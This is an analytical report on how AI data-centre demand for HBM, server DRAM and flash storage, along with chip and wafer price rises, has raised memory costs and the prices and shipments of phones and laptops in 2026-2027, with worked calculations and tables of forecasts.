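Moving to a new process adds more to a processor's cost than the price rise does. At the same die size and yield, a 3-nanometre processor from a $20,000 wafer costs about $40, so moving to 2 nanometres added about $20. Bai (2026) estimated for Counterpoint Research, in *iPhone 17 Pro Max vs iPhone 18 Pro Max (E) BoM Cost*, that parts for the 1-terabyte iPhone 18 Pro Max would cost nearly $300 more than those for the previous year's model. The new processor and its packaging were the second-largest reason for the increase, after memory.

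A $6 increase would probably not change the price of an iPhone by itself. SemiAnalysis puts the iPhone's gross margin at 41.5 per cent, and Apple would have to charge about $10 more to keep that margin. Apple usually changes iPhone prices in much larger steps. TrendForce's *Inside iPhone 18 Pro and Duo* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the Pro models' starting prices had gone up by $100 because of memory. Wafer costs could still help justify the next increase of that size, most likely in September 2027, when Apple would normally set prices for new models made with the more expensive wafers.

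### Processor makers' own price rises

Android phone makers buy finished processors from Qualcomm and MediaTek, which set the prices, rather than wafers from TSMC. *Not just RAM, even chip running inside phones to become costlier* (Sriram, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Qualcomm would raise processor prices by a double-digit percentage from 1 September 2026. On a flagship processor that cost, say, $200, even a 10 per cent rise would add $20. That is more than three times the effect of a 10 per cent rise in wafer prices on a chip like the A20 Pro.

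Qualcomm's increase began nearly two months before the CoWoS report and four months before TSMC's 2027 wafer prices, so neither had yet raised its costs. Its new flagship processor may still have cost more to make. TrendForce reported in September that Qualcomm and MediaTek were expected to move to N2P, a more advanced version of the 2-nanometre process that Apple is thought to use. Qualcomm may also have been preparing for TSMC's next increase, or charging more while supplies were short.

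The cost of mobile chipsets had already risen about 12 per cent over a year, according to an internal Samsung report cited in TrendForce's November 2025 article. A further 10 per cent rise would leave them about 23 per cent more expensive than before the first increase. Samsung can avoid some of this by using its own Exynos 2600, which it makes on its 2-nanometre process, in Galaxy phones. Most smaller Android brands have no processor of their own and can only try to get Qualcomm and MediaTek to compete on price, which is harder when both depend on TSMC.

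## How AI data centres raise memory prices for device makers

Phone memory comes from the same factories as the memory in AI servers. When data-centre orders grow faster than production, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron can fill those orders by making less memory for phones and laptops.

In September 2025, before the steepest price rises, TrendForce's *DRAM Prices to Continue Rising in 4Q25, Server Demand Surges Ahead* (2025) reported that the three companies were already using most of their advanced production for HBM and high-end server DRAM, which left less for PCs, phones and other consumer goods.

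The industry calls all DRAM other than HBM "conventional". New PCs and most new servers use DDR5, which comes in modules called RDIMMs when it is made for servers. Phones use LPDDR, a low-power type. The memory cells are much the same in each type, so a manufacturer can switch a production line between types far more quickly than it can build a new line.

Some AI servers use LPDDR5X, the type of memory in expensive phones. According to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26*, demand for AI servers raised shipments of LPDDR5X, as well as HBM and RDIMMs. Nvidia's Vera server processor can have up to 1.5 terabytes of LPDDR5X. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) forecasts that the average phone made in 2026 will have 8.5 gigabytes of DRAM, so one fully equipped Vera has as much memory as 176 phones. A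 rack with 72 Rubin processors has 36 Veras, which together can have as much memory as more than 6,000 phones.

### Why HBM takes up more of a wafer

HBM's share of factory capacity is larger than its share of the bits produced. Micron told investors in March 2024 that HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, took about three times as many wafers as DDR5 to produce the same number of bits on the same process.

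Die size explains part of the difference. Wccftech's *You Can Blame LPDDR5X For Smartphone Price Increases In 2026* put an HBM die at 35 to 45 per cent larger than a comparable DRAM die. Makers also lose good dies when they stack them. If each of twelve layers had a 98 per cent chance of surviving assembly, only 78 per cent of the stacks would work. Those losses and a die 40 per cent larger would give a ratio of about 1.8, so Micron's ratio of three implies heavier losses or other differences between the designs. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* also put HBM's manufacturing cost at about three times that of conventional DRAM, but that is weaker evidence of wafer use, because stacking and testing cost money without using more silicon.

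Suppose a factory processes 100 wafers a week. Each wafer can provide 3,000 gigabytes of conventional DRAM or 1,000 gigabytes of HBM, and the factory switches ten wafers from conventional DRAM to HBM.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers used for HBM | 20 | 30 |
| HBM produced | 20,000 GB | 30,000 GB |
| Conventional DRAM produced | 240,000 GB | 210,000 GB |
| Total | 260,000 GB | 240,000 GB |

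Total output falls by 8 per cent, although the factory processes as many wafers as before. Output of conventional DRAM falls by 12.5 per cent, and the supply left for device makers could fall much further. If servers took half of the conventional DRAM before the change and now need 10 per cent more, phones and PCs get 78,000 gigabytes instead of 120,000, a fall of 35 per cent.

In general, if a share *s* of the wafers goes to HBM and HBM needs *k* times as many wafers per bit as conventional memory, the factory produces 1 − *s*(1 − 1/*k*) times as many bits as it could without HBM. If *k* were only 1.8, the factory could make the extra 10,000 gigabytes of HBM from six wafers instead of ten, and conventional output would fall by 18,000 gigabytes instead of 30,000.

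### Which memory earns the most

HBM's use of wafers only partly explains the rise in memory prices, because HBM wasn't the most profitable memory in 2026. In October 2025, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) predicted that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM3E during 2026. *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026), from TrendForce's memory-price service DRAMeXchange, supports that prediction, reporting that HBM contract prices had fallen in 2026 while conventional DRAM prices rose sharply. TechInsights also found the two selling for nearly the same price per bit, although HBM costs more to make.

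If a wafer yields three times as many gigabytes of LPDDR5 as of HBM, HBM must sell for three times as much per gigabyte to earn the same revenue. Wccftech's *Mobile DRAM prices expected to increase by 100 quarter over quarter* relayed a SemiAnalysis estimate from early 2026 that LPDDR5 cost about $10 a gigabyte. The rises that TrendForce reported for the next two quarters would have taken that to $19 to $21, so HBM would need to sell for about $60 a gigabyte to earn as much per wafer. TrendForce forecasts a lower price for HBM4 in 2027, at $3 to $5.50 a gigabit ($24 to $44 a gigabyte), according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

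Server modules therefore probably gave memory makers a stronger reason than HBM to move production away from phones and PCs in 2026. They still produce HBM partly because they have promised it to large customers, and TechInsights expects HBM to become more expensive relative to other memory over the rest of the decade. Even at the bottom of TrendForce's range, higher HBM prices would cost Nvidia far more than the CoWoS rise. On a chip with 288 gigabytes, a price increase from Epoch AI's estimate of $15 a gigabyte to $24 would add about $2,600, ten times the largest packaging increase estimated for Rubin.

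### Why production can't catch up quickly

A new memory factory usually takes two to three years to build, equip and bring into full production, and the makers had few under way when the shortage began. TrendForce's *Memory Industry to Maintain Cautious CapEx in 2026, with Limited Impact* (2025) forecast that the industry's investment in DRAM would rise by only 14 per cent in 2026, from $53.7 billion to $61.3 billion, with much of it going into newer processes and HBM rather than more wafers. The makers had reason to be careful, since all three had lost billions of dollars on memory in the 2023 slump.

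So for 2026 they have relied mainly on fitting more bits on each wafer. This only partly makes up for production that moves elsewhere. If the factory in the example also got 10 per cent more bits from every wafer, it would make 231,000 gigabytes of conventional DRAM after the move. Of these, 132,000 would go to servers, and devices would get the other 99,000, still 17.5 per cent less than at the start.

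DRAM revenue rose by 59.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, to almost $155 billion, mainly because prices rose, while the number of bits shipped grew little, TrendForce reported. Third-quarter revenue was above $192 billion, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), compared with $41.4 billion a year earlier. SK hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030.

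### How device makers bid for the rest

Cloud companies set the memory price that other buyers must meet. In the first half of 2026 they were more willing than other customers to accept increases, and DRAMeXchange reported that other buyers followed to secure their own supply. Cloud companies may have to leave expensive processors idle if they can't get memory, whereas a phone maker that pays too much for it has to sell its phones at a loss or make fewer of them.

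Cloud companies also have enormous memory budgets, though one widely quoted estimate looks too high. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimated that memory would take 47 per cent of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027. On Huang's figures, about $40 billion of the $60 billion cost of a gigawatt of Rubin systems goes to Nvidia. At a gross margin of 72.5 per cent, Nvidia would spend about $11 billion on everything it buys for those systems, including memory, which is 18 per cent of the $60 billion. Ordinary servers and storage also contain a lot of memory, but hardly enough to raise the average to 68 per cent.

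Weaker phone sales haven't brought phone makers much relief, because memory companies can give the capacity to servers when phone brands order less. 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, reported in October that phone makers' DRAM allocations were still tight even as phone production shrank. Phone makers have also kept buying without urgent need. By August they held 12 to 14 weeks of stock, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* (2026), but were still trying to buy the quantities in their contracts so that they would have priority in 2027.

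In spring 2026, PC makers that received less memory than they had ordered had to pay more to suppliers or to companies that buy memory chips and assemble them into modules, according to DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026). PC makers were still buying heavily in October because they expected even less memory to be available in 2027.

Cheap devices have an additional problem because many use older memory, such as DDR4 or LPDDR4X, which the three largest makers are phasing out for newer products. Taiwanese companies such as Nanya and Winbond are expanding to fill the gap, but DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) reported in July that their extra DDR4 didn't fully replace what the larger makers had withdrawn.

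### How much capacity buyers have already reserved

Multi-year supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available DRAM and NAND capacity, according to an IDC report that Gangwar (2026) covered on 3 December in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. The next day, Faisal (2026) wrote in *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More* that AI data centres were taking half the world's memory, which goes further than IDC's finding. Phone brands also have supply agreements, so some of the reserved half may be for devices.

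Other estimates of reserved capacity are broadly compatible with IDC's. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) reported in October that agreements of three to five years covered up to 70 per cent of makers' capacity. That is a maximum, so an average of about half is plausible. *AI Could Wipe Out Budget Smartphones In 2027* (Sohail, 2026) gives a forecast that AI hardware will take more than 60 per cent of DRAM in 2027, but this refers to memory use rather than capacity reserved under contract.

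When memory makers reserve capacity for some customers, any shortage falls more heavily on the rest. Suppose a maker has promised 50 of every 100 gigabytes it produces to customers with long-term agreements. If those customers become entitled to another five and output stays the same, everyone else gets 45 instead of 50, or 10 per cent less.

This may explain a report in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) that industry sources expected the leading makers' DRAM supply to shrink by 30 to 50 per cent for two to three quarters. Total production is very unlikely to fall that far. 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026), a Chinese summary of TrendForce's December research, describes shipments as still growing. The sources more likely meant the memory left for customers without firm agreements.

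Long-term agreements can affect prices as well as quantities. Nearly half of DRAM purchases in the fourth quarter of 2026 had a price ceiling under such an agreement, according to 第一财经. If half the market paid 5 per cent more and the average rise was 12.5 per cent, the other half would have to pay 20 per cent more. But phone makers haven't always faced the larger increases. TrendForce expected them to pay 8 to 13 per cent more in the third quarter, while DRAMeXchange's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases; Server DRAM Contract Prices Expected to Rise* (2026) forecast a rise of 13 to 18 per cent for server DRAM. Phone makers had plenty of stock by then, so they could resist increases more easily.

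### NAND flash

Data centres compete with phone and laptop makers for NAND flash by buying solid-state drives to store AI models and the data those models use. TrendForce's *4Q25 Memory Price Forecast* (2025) reports that a shortage of hard disks in late 2025 also led data centres to place urgent orders for flash drives. HBM has no direct effect on the supply of NAND flash, because it contains only DRAM.

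Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) cites a TrendForce estimate that data centres were on course to buy over 80 per cent more flash storage in 2026 than in 2025, measured in bits. Phone storage uses some of the same production capacity as data-centre drives but earns much less. DRAMeXchange reported that, in the second quarter, phone storage had the worst shortage of any flash product.

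Moving DRAM wafers to HBM cuts the total number of bits produced. Moving NAND wafers from phones to data centres doesn't, but a large enough increase in data centres' share still leaves fewer bits for other buyers. Suppose data centres took 30 of every 100 bits in 2025, and output grew by 15 per cent in 2026. If data centres then took 80 per cent more bits, they would have 54 of 115. That would leave 61 for phones, laptops, memory cards and everything else, 13 per cent less than the year before.

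The shortage was fairly small. Circuits Assembly's *NAND Flash Shortages to Ease in Second Half of 2027* cited a TrendForce estimate that supply would fall 4 to 5 per cent short of demand in 2026. Yet TrendForce forecast a price rise of 70 to 75 per cent for the second quarter alone. Buyers were stockpiling because they feared that servers would use up the supply, and suppliers were limiting sales of laptop drives to keep prices high. Prices that rise this way can also fall quickly once buyers stop worrying.

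A fall in NAND flash prices now seems likely. Some cloud companies began cutting orders for server memory and data-centre drives in the fourth quarter, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). Other cloud companies quickly took the DRAM, so the DRAM market stayed tight. TrendForce doesn't expect this to happen with NAND flash, and it forecasts a surplus in 2027 as demand falls and output grows. As recently as October, it expected price rises for data-centre drives to speed up, so its timing could be wrong again.

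### Contract prices since late 2025

Memory makers and large buyers normally agree contract prices every quarter. The percentages in the table show the change from the previous quarter and, except for one phone figure, come from TrendForce. Most are forecasts made shortly before or during the quarter they cover, but the conventional DRAM figure for the first quarter of 2026 is a later survey result.

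| Quarter | Conventional DRAM, including PC DRAM | Phone DRAM | NAND flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +45 to 50 per cent | Faster rise than in Q3 | +5 to 10 per cent |
| Q1 2026 | +93 to 98 per cent | +58 to 63 per cent, uncertain | +55 to 60 per cent |
| Q2 2026 | +58 to 63 per cent | +70 to 75 per cent for LPDDR4X, +78 to 83 per cent for LPDDR5X | +70 to 75 per cent |
| Q3 2026 | +13 to 18 per cent | +8 to 13 per cent | +10 to 15 per cent |
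| Q4 2026 | +10 to 15 per cent | Smaller rise than in Q3 | +15 to 20 per cent |
| Q1 2027, forecast | +5 to 10 per cent | Supply still tight | 0 to −5 per cent |

The first row shows how far early forecasts underestimated the surge. TrendForce first expected conventional DRAM prices to rise by 8 to 13 per cent in the fourth quarter of 2025, then raised its forecast to 18 to 23 per cent and, by late November, to 45 to 50 per cent, SemiMedia (2025) reported. The NAND figure for that quarter, from I-Connect007's *Inference AI Driving Structural Shifts in High-Capacity Storage, Nearline SSD Demand Surges*, is also an early forecast, so it may be too low.

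PC DRAM prices rose at least as fast as the average when increases were steepest. TrendForce expected them to at least double in the first quarter of 2026, according to EMSNow's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded*. It expected them to keep rising in each of the next three quarters, but more slowly after June.

The phone figure for the first quarter of 2026 is the least reliable in the table. Wccftech reported a rise of 58 to 63 per cent for that quarter and a forecast of 93 to 98 per cent for the next. TrendForce gave the same two ranges for conventional DRAM, but with 93 to 98 per cent in the first quarter and 58 to 63 per cent in the second, so Wccftech may have mixed them up. TrendForce's estimate for phone DRAM in the second quarter, published in May, is lower than 93 per cent.

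Together, the rises would make conventional DRAM 5.5 to 6.6 times as expensive at the end of 2026 as in the third quarter of 2025, and NAND flash 3.5 to 4.3 times as expensive. The total DRAM increase by the second quarter of 2026 was between 4.4 and 4.8 times, which matches the four- to fivefold rise that TSMC mentioned in July.

Prices are now rising much more slowly. In November, TrendForce forecast that conventional DRAM prices would rise by 5 to 10 per cent in the first quarter of 2027, 3 to 8 per cent in the second, and no more than 5 per cent in each of the last two, EconoTimes reported. Counterpoint also expects smaller rises early in the year and stable prices by mid-year. 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026) gives a forecast of flat or slightly lower NAND flash prices in the first quarter and a broader decline from the second.

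Even with slower price rises, a company that buys the same amount of DRAM every quarter would pay about 45 per cent more in 2027 than in 2026, using the midpoints of TrendForce's ranges, because prices were still relatively low at the beginning of 2026. The first broad fall in conventional DRAM prices would come in early 2028 under the firm's central scenario, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026). Laptop makers could therefore get cheaper storage about a year before cheaper working memory.

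### Why memory affects every phone and laptop

Phone makers can do without CoWoS, but not without DRAM and NAND flash. They can put less of each in a phone, but the phone needs both to work.

Device makers can't avoid higher memory prices by changing suppliers. TrendForce expected CXMT, a Chinese company that mainly makes conventional DRAM, to raise its phone memory prices faster than Samsung in the third quarter to close the gap between their prices. Suppliers can benefit from the shortage without selling to AI companies, because their customers have few alternatives.

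CoWoS can still affect phones indirectly, through how much TSMC produces rather than what it charges. A wafer that holds 12 Rubin processors, each with 288 gigabytes of HBM, needs about 3,500 gigabytes. At Micron's three-to-one ratio, making that HBM uses enough DRAM wafers for 10,400 gigabytes of conventional memory, as much as 1,200 average phones contain. If TSMC packages more AI chips and the memory makers supply the HBM for them, less capacity remains for phone memory until new factories open. A higher CoWoS price would, if anything, leave more DRAM for other buyers by reducing orders for AI chips.

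## How memory costs have changed the prices of phones and laptops

The memory shortage has raised the cost of cheap phones by a larger percentage than that of expensive ones. Expensive phones usually contain more memory, but memory makes up a larger share of a cheap phone's cost. Makers of cheap phones also earn the least profit with which to absorb the increase.

### Memory's share of the cost of parts

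Counterpoint estimates that memory now makes up 54 per cent of the total cost of a low-end phone's parts, up from 20 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 (cited in Baburajan, 2026, *Global Smartphone Market to Crash 12.6% in 2027*).

The rise in memory prices is large enough to explain the change. If memory starts at a share *s* of the total and becomes *k* times as expensive, while the other parts cost the same as before, its new share is:

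*ks* / (1 − *s* + *ks*)

IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) put the rise in memory costs at about 350 per cent in a year, which makes *k* 4.5. If memory started at 20 per cent of the cost of a phone's parts, its share would rise to 53 per cent, and the parts would cost 70 per cent more in total. Counterpoint Research's *Reshuffling the BoM* (2026) reported the same increase for low-end phones in the year to the second quarter.

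Memory initially made up a smaller share of the cost of more expensive phones. IDC (2025) estimated in December that it accounted for 15 to 20 per cent of the bill of materials for a mid-range phone and 10 to 15 per cent for a flagship. MacTech (2026) cites a Counterpoint figure of just over 10 per cent for the iPhone 17 Pro Max. In March, Counterpoint Research's *Memory Price Surge Triggers Shifts in Smartphone BOM Structure* (2026) forecast that memory's share would reach 41 per cent by the second quarter for an Android flagship with 16 gigabytes of DRAM and 512 gigabytes of storage. By July, DRAM alone cost more than the processor in such phones.

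These estimates cover phones, but the formula also gives a rough figure for laptops. If memory made up 15 per cent of a laptop's parts cost before the shortage, the same price rise would increase its share to 44 per cent. The share would be lower for a manufacturer that had bought memory early or had capped the price in a long-term agreement.

| Device | Share before most of the price rises | Share in 2026 | Basis |
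|---|---|---|---|
| Low-end phone | 20 per cent | 43 per cent in the first quarter, 54 per cent in the latest estimate | Counterpoint |
| Mid-range phone | 15 to 20 per cent | 40 per cent in the second quarter, nearly 50 per cent in the latest estimate | IDC, then Counterpoint |
| Android flagship | 10 to 15 per cent | 41 per cent in the second quarter | IDC, then Counterpoint's forecast |
| Laptop | 15 per cent | 44 per cent | Illustrative calculation |

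NDTV's *Smartphones, Laptops to Get More Expensive As AI's Latest Side Effects* gives a much lower estimate from the Indian research firm Techarc, which puts memory's share at 8 to 12 per cent for current phones. That is close to the share for flagships before the shortage, but it is hard to believe for cheap phones in 2026.

### How much prices must rise to protect margins

A device's gross margin is the share of its price left after subtracting the cost of making it. To keep the same margin when costs rise, a seller must raise the price by the added cost divided by (1 − margin). At a margin of 20 per cent, cost is 80 per cent of the price, so $10 of added cost requires a price rise of $10/0.8, or $12.50.

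*This Festive Season, Smartphone Buyers Have To Pay More And Expect Less* (Naidu, 2026) quotes an example from Tarun Pathak, a vice president at Counterpoint. The memory in a phone that sells for Rs 10,000 in India, or about $100, cost Rs 1,200 to 1,500 a year earlier and now costs Rs 5,000, an increase of Rs 3,500 to 3,800. If the manufacturer had a gross margin of 10 per cent, or Rs 1,000, it would lose at least Rs 2,500 on every phone by absorbing the increase. To keep its 10 per cent margin, it would have to charge Rs 3,900 to 4,200 more, a rise of about 40 per cent. The shop price would rise further, because India's sales tax applies to the increase too.

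Counterpoint estimates that the parts in the 1-terabyte iPhone 18 Pro Max cost nearly $300 more than those in its predecessor. Apple would have to raise the price by nearly $300 to make the same dollar profit on each phone, or by about $510 to keep the iPhone's estimated gross margin of 41.5 per cent.

The $100 increase in the iPhone 18 Pro models' starting prices would preserve that margin only if costs had risen by $58.50 or less. The starting models have much less storage than the 1-terabyte version, so their costs rose less. Apple can also recover more from people who buy extra storage, and Counterpoint expected phone makers to price their storage options differently for this reason. It also expected the next flagships to have slightly lower gross margins than their 2025 equivalents, even after price rises.

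In March, Counterpoint expected retail prices to rise by about $30 for low-end phones and $150 to $200 for some flagships. Flagship parts would cost $100 to $150 more, so manufacturers would be raising prices by somewhat more than their costs. Memory prices have risen a lot since then, which may be why the increase for a cheap phone is larger in the Indian example.

### Apple's price rises

Apple held its prices steady at first. In April it said that existing inventory had helped keep its gross margin above investors' expectations, according to *Apple raises prices of MacBooks, iPads as memory costs skyrocket* (2026), a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg. But Xinhua's *Apple raises prices of some Macs, iPads amid surging memory chip costs* (2026) reports that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, also warned that month that memory costs would be significantly higher in the quarter to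 27 June and that their effect would grow afterwards.

In June, Cook told the Wall Street Journal that price increases were "unavoidable" because memory and storage chip prices had quadrupled in a year. On 25 June, Apple raised the prices of Macs and iPads that were already on sale.

| Model | Old US price | New US price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Neo | $599 | $699 | 17 per cent |
| 13-inch MacBook Air, 512 GB | $1,099 | $1,299 | 18 per cent |
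| MacBook Pro, 1 TB | $1,699 | $1,999 | 18 per cent |
| 11-inch iPad Air, 128 GB | $599 | $749 | 25 per cent |
| 11-inch iPad Pro, 256 GB | $999 | $1,199 | 20 per cent |

Apple also raised the prices of its HomePod speakers and Apple TV box, but it did not change iPhone prices until the new models arrived in September. The M6 MacBook Pro's predecessor had one price before the June increase and a higher one after it, so any price comparison between the two models depends on which of those prices it uses.

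Apple probably waited until June because it was still using cheaper memory. Faisal Kawoosa, Techarc's chief analyst, told NDTV that Apple and a few other large brands had contracts that fixed prices for a period. Such contracts only postpone an increase, because the buyer has to negotiate again when they expire.

Whether Apple could have avoided the price rises depends on how much profit it was prepared to give up. Jagabathula (2026), in *NYU Stern pricing expert*, argues that the rises resulted mainly from limited supply. Apple could accept a lower margin, but spending more wouldn't quickly increase the supply of memory. When a company can't make enough devices to meet demand at the old price, raising the price reduces demand to match supply.

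The available figures suggest that Apple did not run badly short of devices, which weakens that argument. In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) forecast that iPhone shipments would fall by only 1.3 per cent that year. The forecast covers phones, not Macs or iPads, but it suggests that Apple could get most of the memory it needed. Protecting its margin therefore explains the June price increases at least as well as rationing scarce supply does. If Apple kept a gross margin of 40 per cent, the extra $200 for a MacBook Air would cover $120 of added cost.

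### Other phone and PC makers

Samsung raised prices when it launched the Galaxy S26 in early 2026. Business Today reported that in India the standard model cost Rs 6,000 more than its predecessor and the Ultra Rs 10,000 more. Samsung makes its own memory, but using it in phones still has a cost, because Samsung could sell the same chips to other customers at the higher market price.

Chinese brands also raised the prices of phones already on sale. Business Today reported increases in India of about Rs 2,000 for the Vivo T4 5G and the iQOO Z10, and Rs 1,500 to 2,500 for the cheaper T4x 5G and Z10x, depending on storage. Gangwar wrote that Xiaomi had raised the prices of several phones during the year. According to TrendForce research cited by Baburajan, Xiaomi was reducing production in the fourth quarter to protect its profits. Samsung was also cutting production, because it had unsold flagship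 phones.

Lenovo, Dell and HP have all signalled substantial price increases, Jagabathula wrote in July. Apple can absorb higher memory costs more comfortably because its margins are higher. If memory added $150 to the cost of making an $800 laptop, a PC maker with a gross margin of 20 per cent would see its gross profit fall from $160 to $10 unless it raised the price. Apple, with a margin of 40 per cent on a $1,099 laptop, would see its gross profit fall from about $440 to $290. Both would have to raise prices by about 23 per cent to keep their percentage margins.

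Investors seem to have seen the same risk. On the day Apple announced its price increases, its shares fell by nearly 5 per cent and Dell's by more than 8 per cent. Several analysts told Reuters that Apple's rivals might need to raise prices more steeply.

### Less memory and fewer models

Some manufacturers have kept prices the same but reduced memory and storage, a change that a price comparison would miss. A phone that once came with 12 gigabytes of DRAM and 256 gigabytes of storage might now have 8 and 128 at the same price, according to iTiger's *IDC Forecasts 11.3% Drop in Global PC Shipments for 2026*, which also forecast lower basic specifications for PCs. At the early-2026 price of about $10 a gigabyte, removing 4 gigabytes of DRAM would save the manufacturer about $40.

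New model names can make such changes harder to notice. An Indian technology journalist told NDTV that Vivo had launched the X300 FE at the price of the slightly better-specified X300, which had since disappeared from online shops. Other companies in India have replaced OLED screens with cheaper LCD ones, or fitted simpler front cameras and slower charging. Pathak thought even these savings weren't enough to control the final price.

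Apple has less room to cut memory in its more expensive phones. Its most powerful on-device AI model needs at least 12 gigabytes of DRAM, Jagabathula writes, so phones with less would lack some of the features Apple uses to sell them.

Wang (2026) reported in July, in *Memory price surge may soften 2026 smartphone shipment declines*, that phone brands were cutting both low-end and mid-range models. Companies shipped 173 million phones priced below $100 in 2025, according to Popal and colleagues, but shipments of these phones in the second quarter of 2026 were almost 60 per cent lower than a year earlier. In their February forecast, Popal and Jeronimo (2026) called this part of the market "permanently uneconomical" because they didn't expect memory prices to return to their old level.

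### What IDC expects for 2026 and 2027

IDC's December forecast put the average phone price at $586 in 2026, up 28.7 per cent from 2025, and at $682 in 2027. IDC expected phone shipments to fall by 14 per cent to 1.09 billion in 2026, and by another 12.6 per cent to 953 million in 2027. It also expected manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

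PC shipments were forecast to fall by 13.9 per cent in 2026, to 255 million, and by 11.2 per cent in 2027. In October, Hale (2026) reported a steeper fall in *The RAMpocalypse has led global PC shipments to drop 20 percent*, probably because the figure compared a single quarter with the same quarter of 2025. IDC expected the average PC price to rise by 15.7 per cent in 2027. It advised people to buy during the holiday season, when some shops were selling laptops with 16 gigabytes of DRAM for less than $500. Those laptops probably contain memory that the manufacturers bought before the latest price increases.

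IDC's forecasts for phones changed greatly during the year. The February figures come from Popal and Jeronimo and from an accompanying article, IDC (2026).

| Date of forecast | Average phone price in 2026 | Change in shipments, 2026 | Change in shipments, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $523 | −12.9 per cent | +1.9 per cent |
| May 2026 | $550 | −13.9 per cent | Not given here |
| August 2026 | $581 | −16.7 per cent | About −3 per cent, implied by the later revision |
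| December 2026 | $586 | −14.0 per cent | −12.6 per cent |

The December forecast was better than August's for 2026 but much worse for 2027, perhaps partly because some manufacturers built more phones early. IDC reported in October that they had raised production plans despite slow sales because they expected parts to become scarcer. Shipments count phones sent to shops and distributors, so unsold phones from late 2026 could reduce shipments in 2027.

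Other forecasters also expected a large fall in smartphone shipments in 2026. Telecompaper's *Smartphone prices to hit record high as volumes fall 12% in 2026* gives an estimate of 12.2 per cent from the research firm Omdia, and Counterpoint forecast 15 per cent. Phone manufacturers were more optimistic in July, when Wang reported that the decline might be less than 10 per cent. Shipments then fell by 22 per cent in the third quarter, the largest year-on-year fall IDC had recorded for any quarter.

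Android phones account for most of the decline because nearly all cheap phones run Android. IDC expected Android shipments to fall by 15.8 per cent in 2027, compared with 2.8 per cent for iPhones. The regional pattern is similar. In May, IDC (2026) forecast that shipments would fall by 23 per cent in the Middle East and Africa in 2026 but by only 6.3 per cent in North America, where 60 per cent of phones shipped in the first quarter cost more than $800.

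### A higher average is not the same as a higher price

The average price of a phone can rise even if no model becomes more expensive, because cheap phones can disappear from the market. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) makes this point, and 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026) attributes the rise in average price that IDC forecasts both to manufacturers passing on costs and to a smaller share of cheap models.

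IDC's figures allow a rough estimate of each effect. The average phone price was about $455 in 2025, when phones below $200 made up 42 per cent of shipments. If those phones cost $130 on average, the rest would have averaged about $690. By 2027, phones below $200 would make up 19 per cent of shipments. Even if the average price in each group stayed the same, the overall average would rise to about $585.

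On these assumptions, the change in the mix of phones sold accounts for $130, or 57 per cent, of the $227 increase between 2025 and 2027. The remaining $97 would require prices to rise by about 17 per cent. The result would change little if the cheap phones averaged $100 or $160 instead.

This method probably overstates how much of the rise in the average price comes from changes in which phones people buy. If a phone's price rises from $180 to $220, it leaves the cheap group, and the calculation counts that as a change in what people buy, even though the phone is the same. IDC expected the major brands to raise prices by 10 to 30 per cent across their ranges, which is a better guide to how much a particular phone's price might rise than the 50 per cent increase in the average over two years.

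The average price also leaves out people who can no longer afford a new phone. When someone who would have bought a $120 phone in 2025 keeps an old one in 2027, the average rises because fewer cheap phones are sold.

### India

The price changes are especially clear in India because cheap phones are a large part of the market there. A PwC India executive quoted in *Not Only Smartphones & PCs; Memory Chip Shortage To Hit India’s AI* (Ghosh, December 2025) said that many manufacturers had already raised the prices of budget laptops and phones by 10 to 15 per cent. By the end of June 2026, the average price of a phone in India had risen by 15 per cent, according to a Counterpoint figure cited by Naidu.

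Much of this rise came from higher prices for the same phones. Pathak said that almost 95 per cent of models became more expensive between January and July, and that Apple was the only company not to raise prices on its existing phones. These increases are stronger evidence of rising prices than the average, which would have risen anyway because fewer of the cheapest phones were sold. Sales of phones below $100 fell by 74 per cent in the second quarter, and their share of the market dropped from 15.6 to 4.5 per cent.

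Those figures imply that the whole market shrank by about 10 per cent in that quarter. Naidu gives a similar fall of 11.1 per cent and a total of 33.2 million phones, but attributes both to the first half of the year. They fit the second quarter better, because IDC expected 128 to 130 million phones for the full year, with a weaker second half.

Phones priced between $100 and $200 kept their share, which suggests they have become the new starting point for many buyers. Some brands also brought back 4G models because low-end 5G phones had become too expensive, and 4G's share rose to 11.1 per cent. IDC described the return to 4G as a temporary measure. The loss of smartphones at around Rs 10,000 could remove the most realistic upgrade for people who still use a basic phone without apps.

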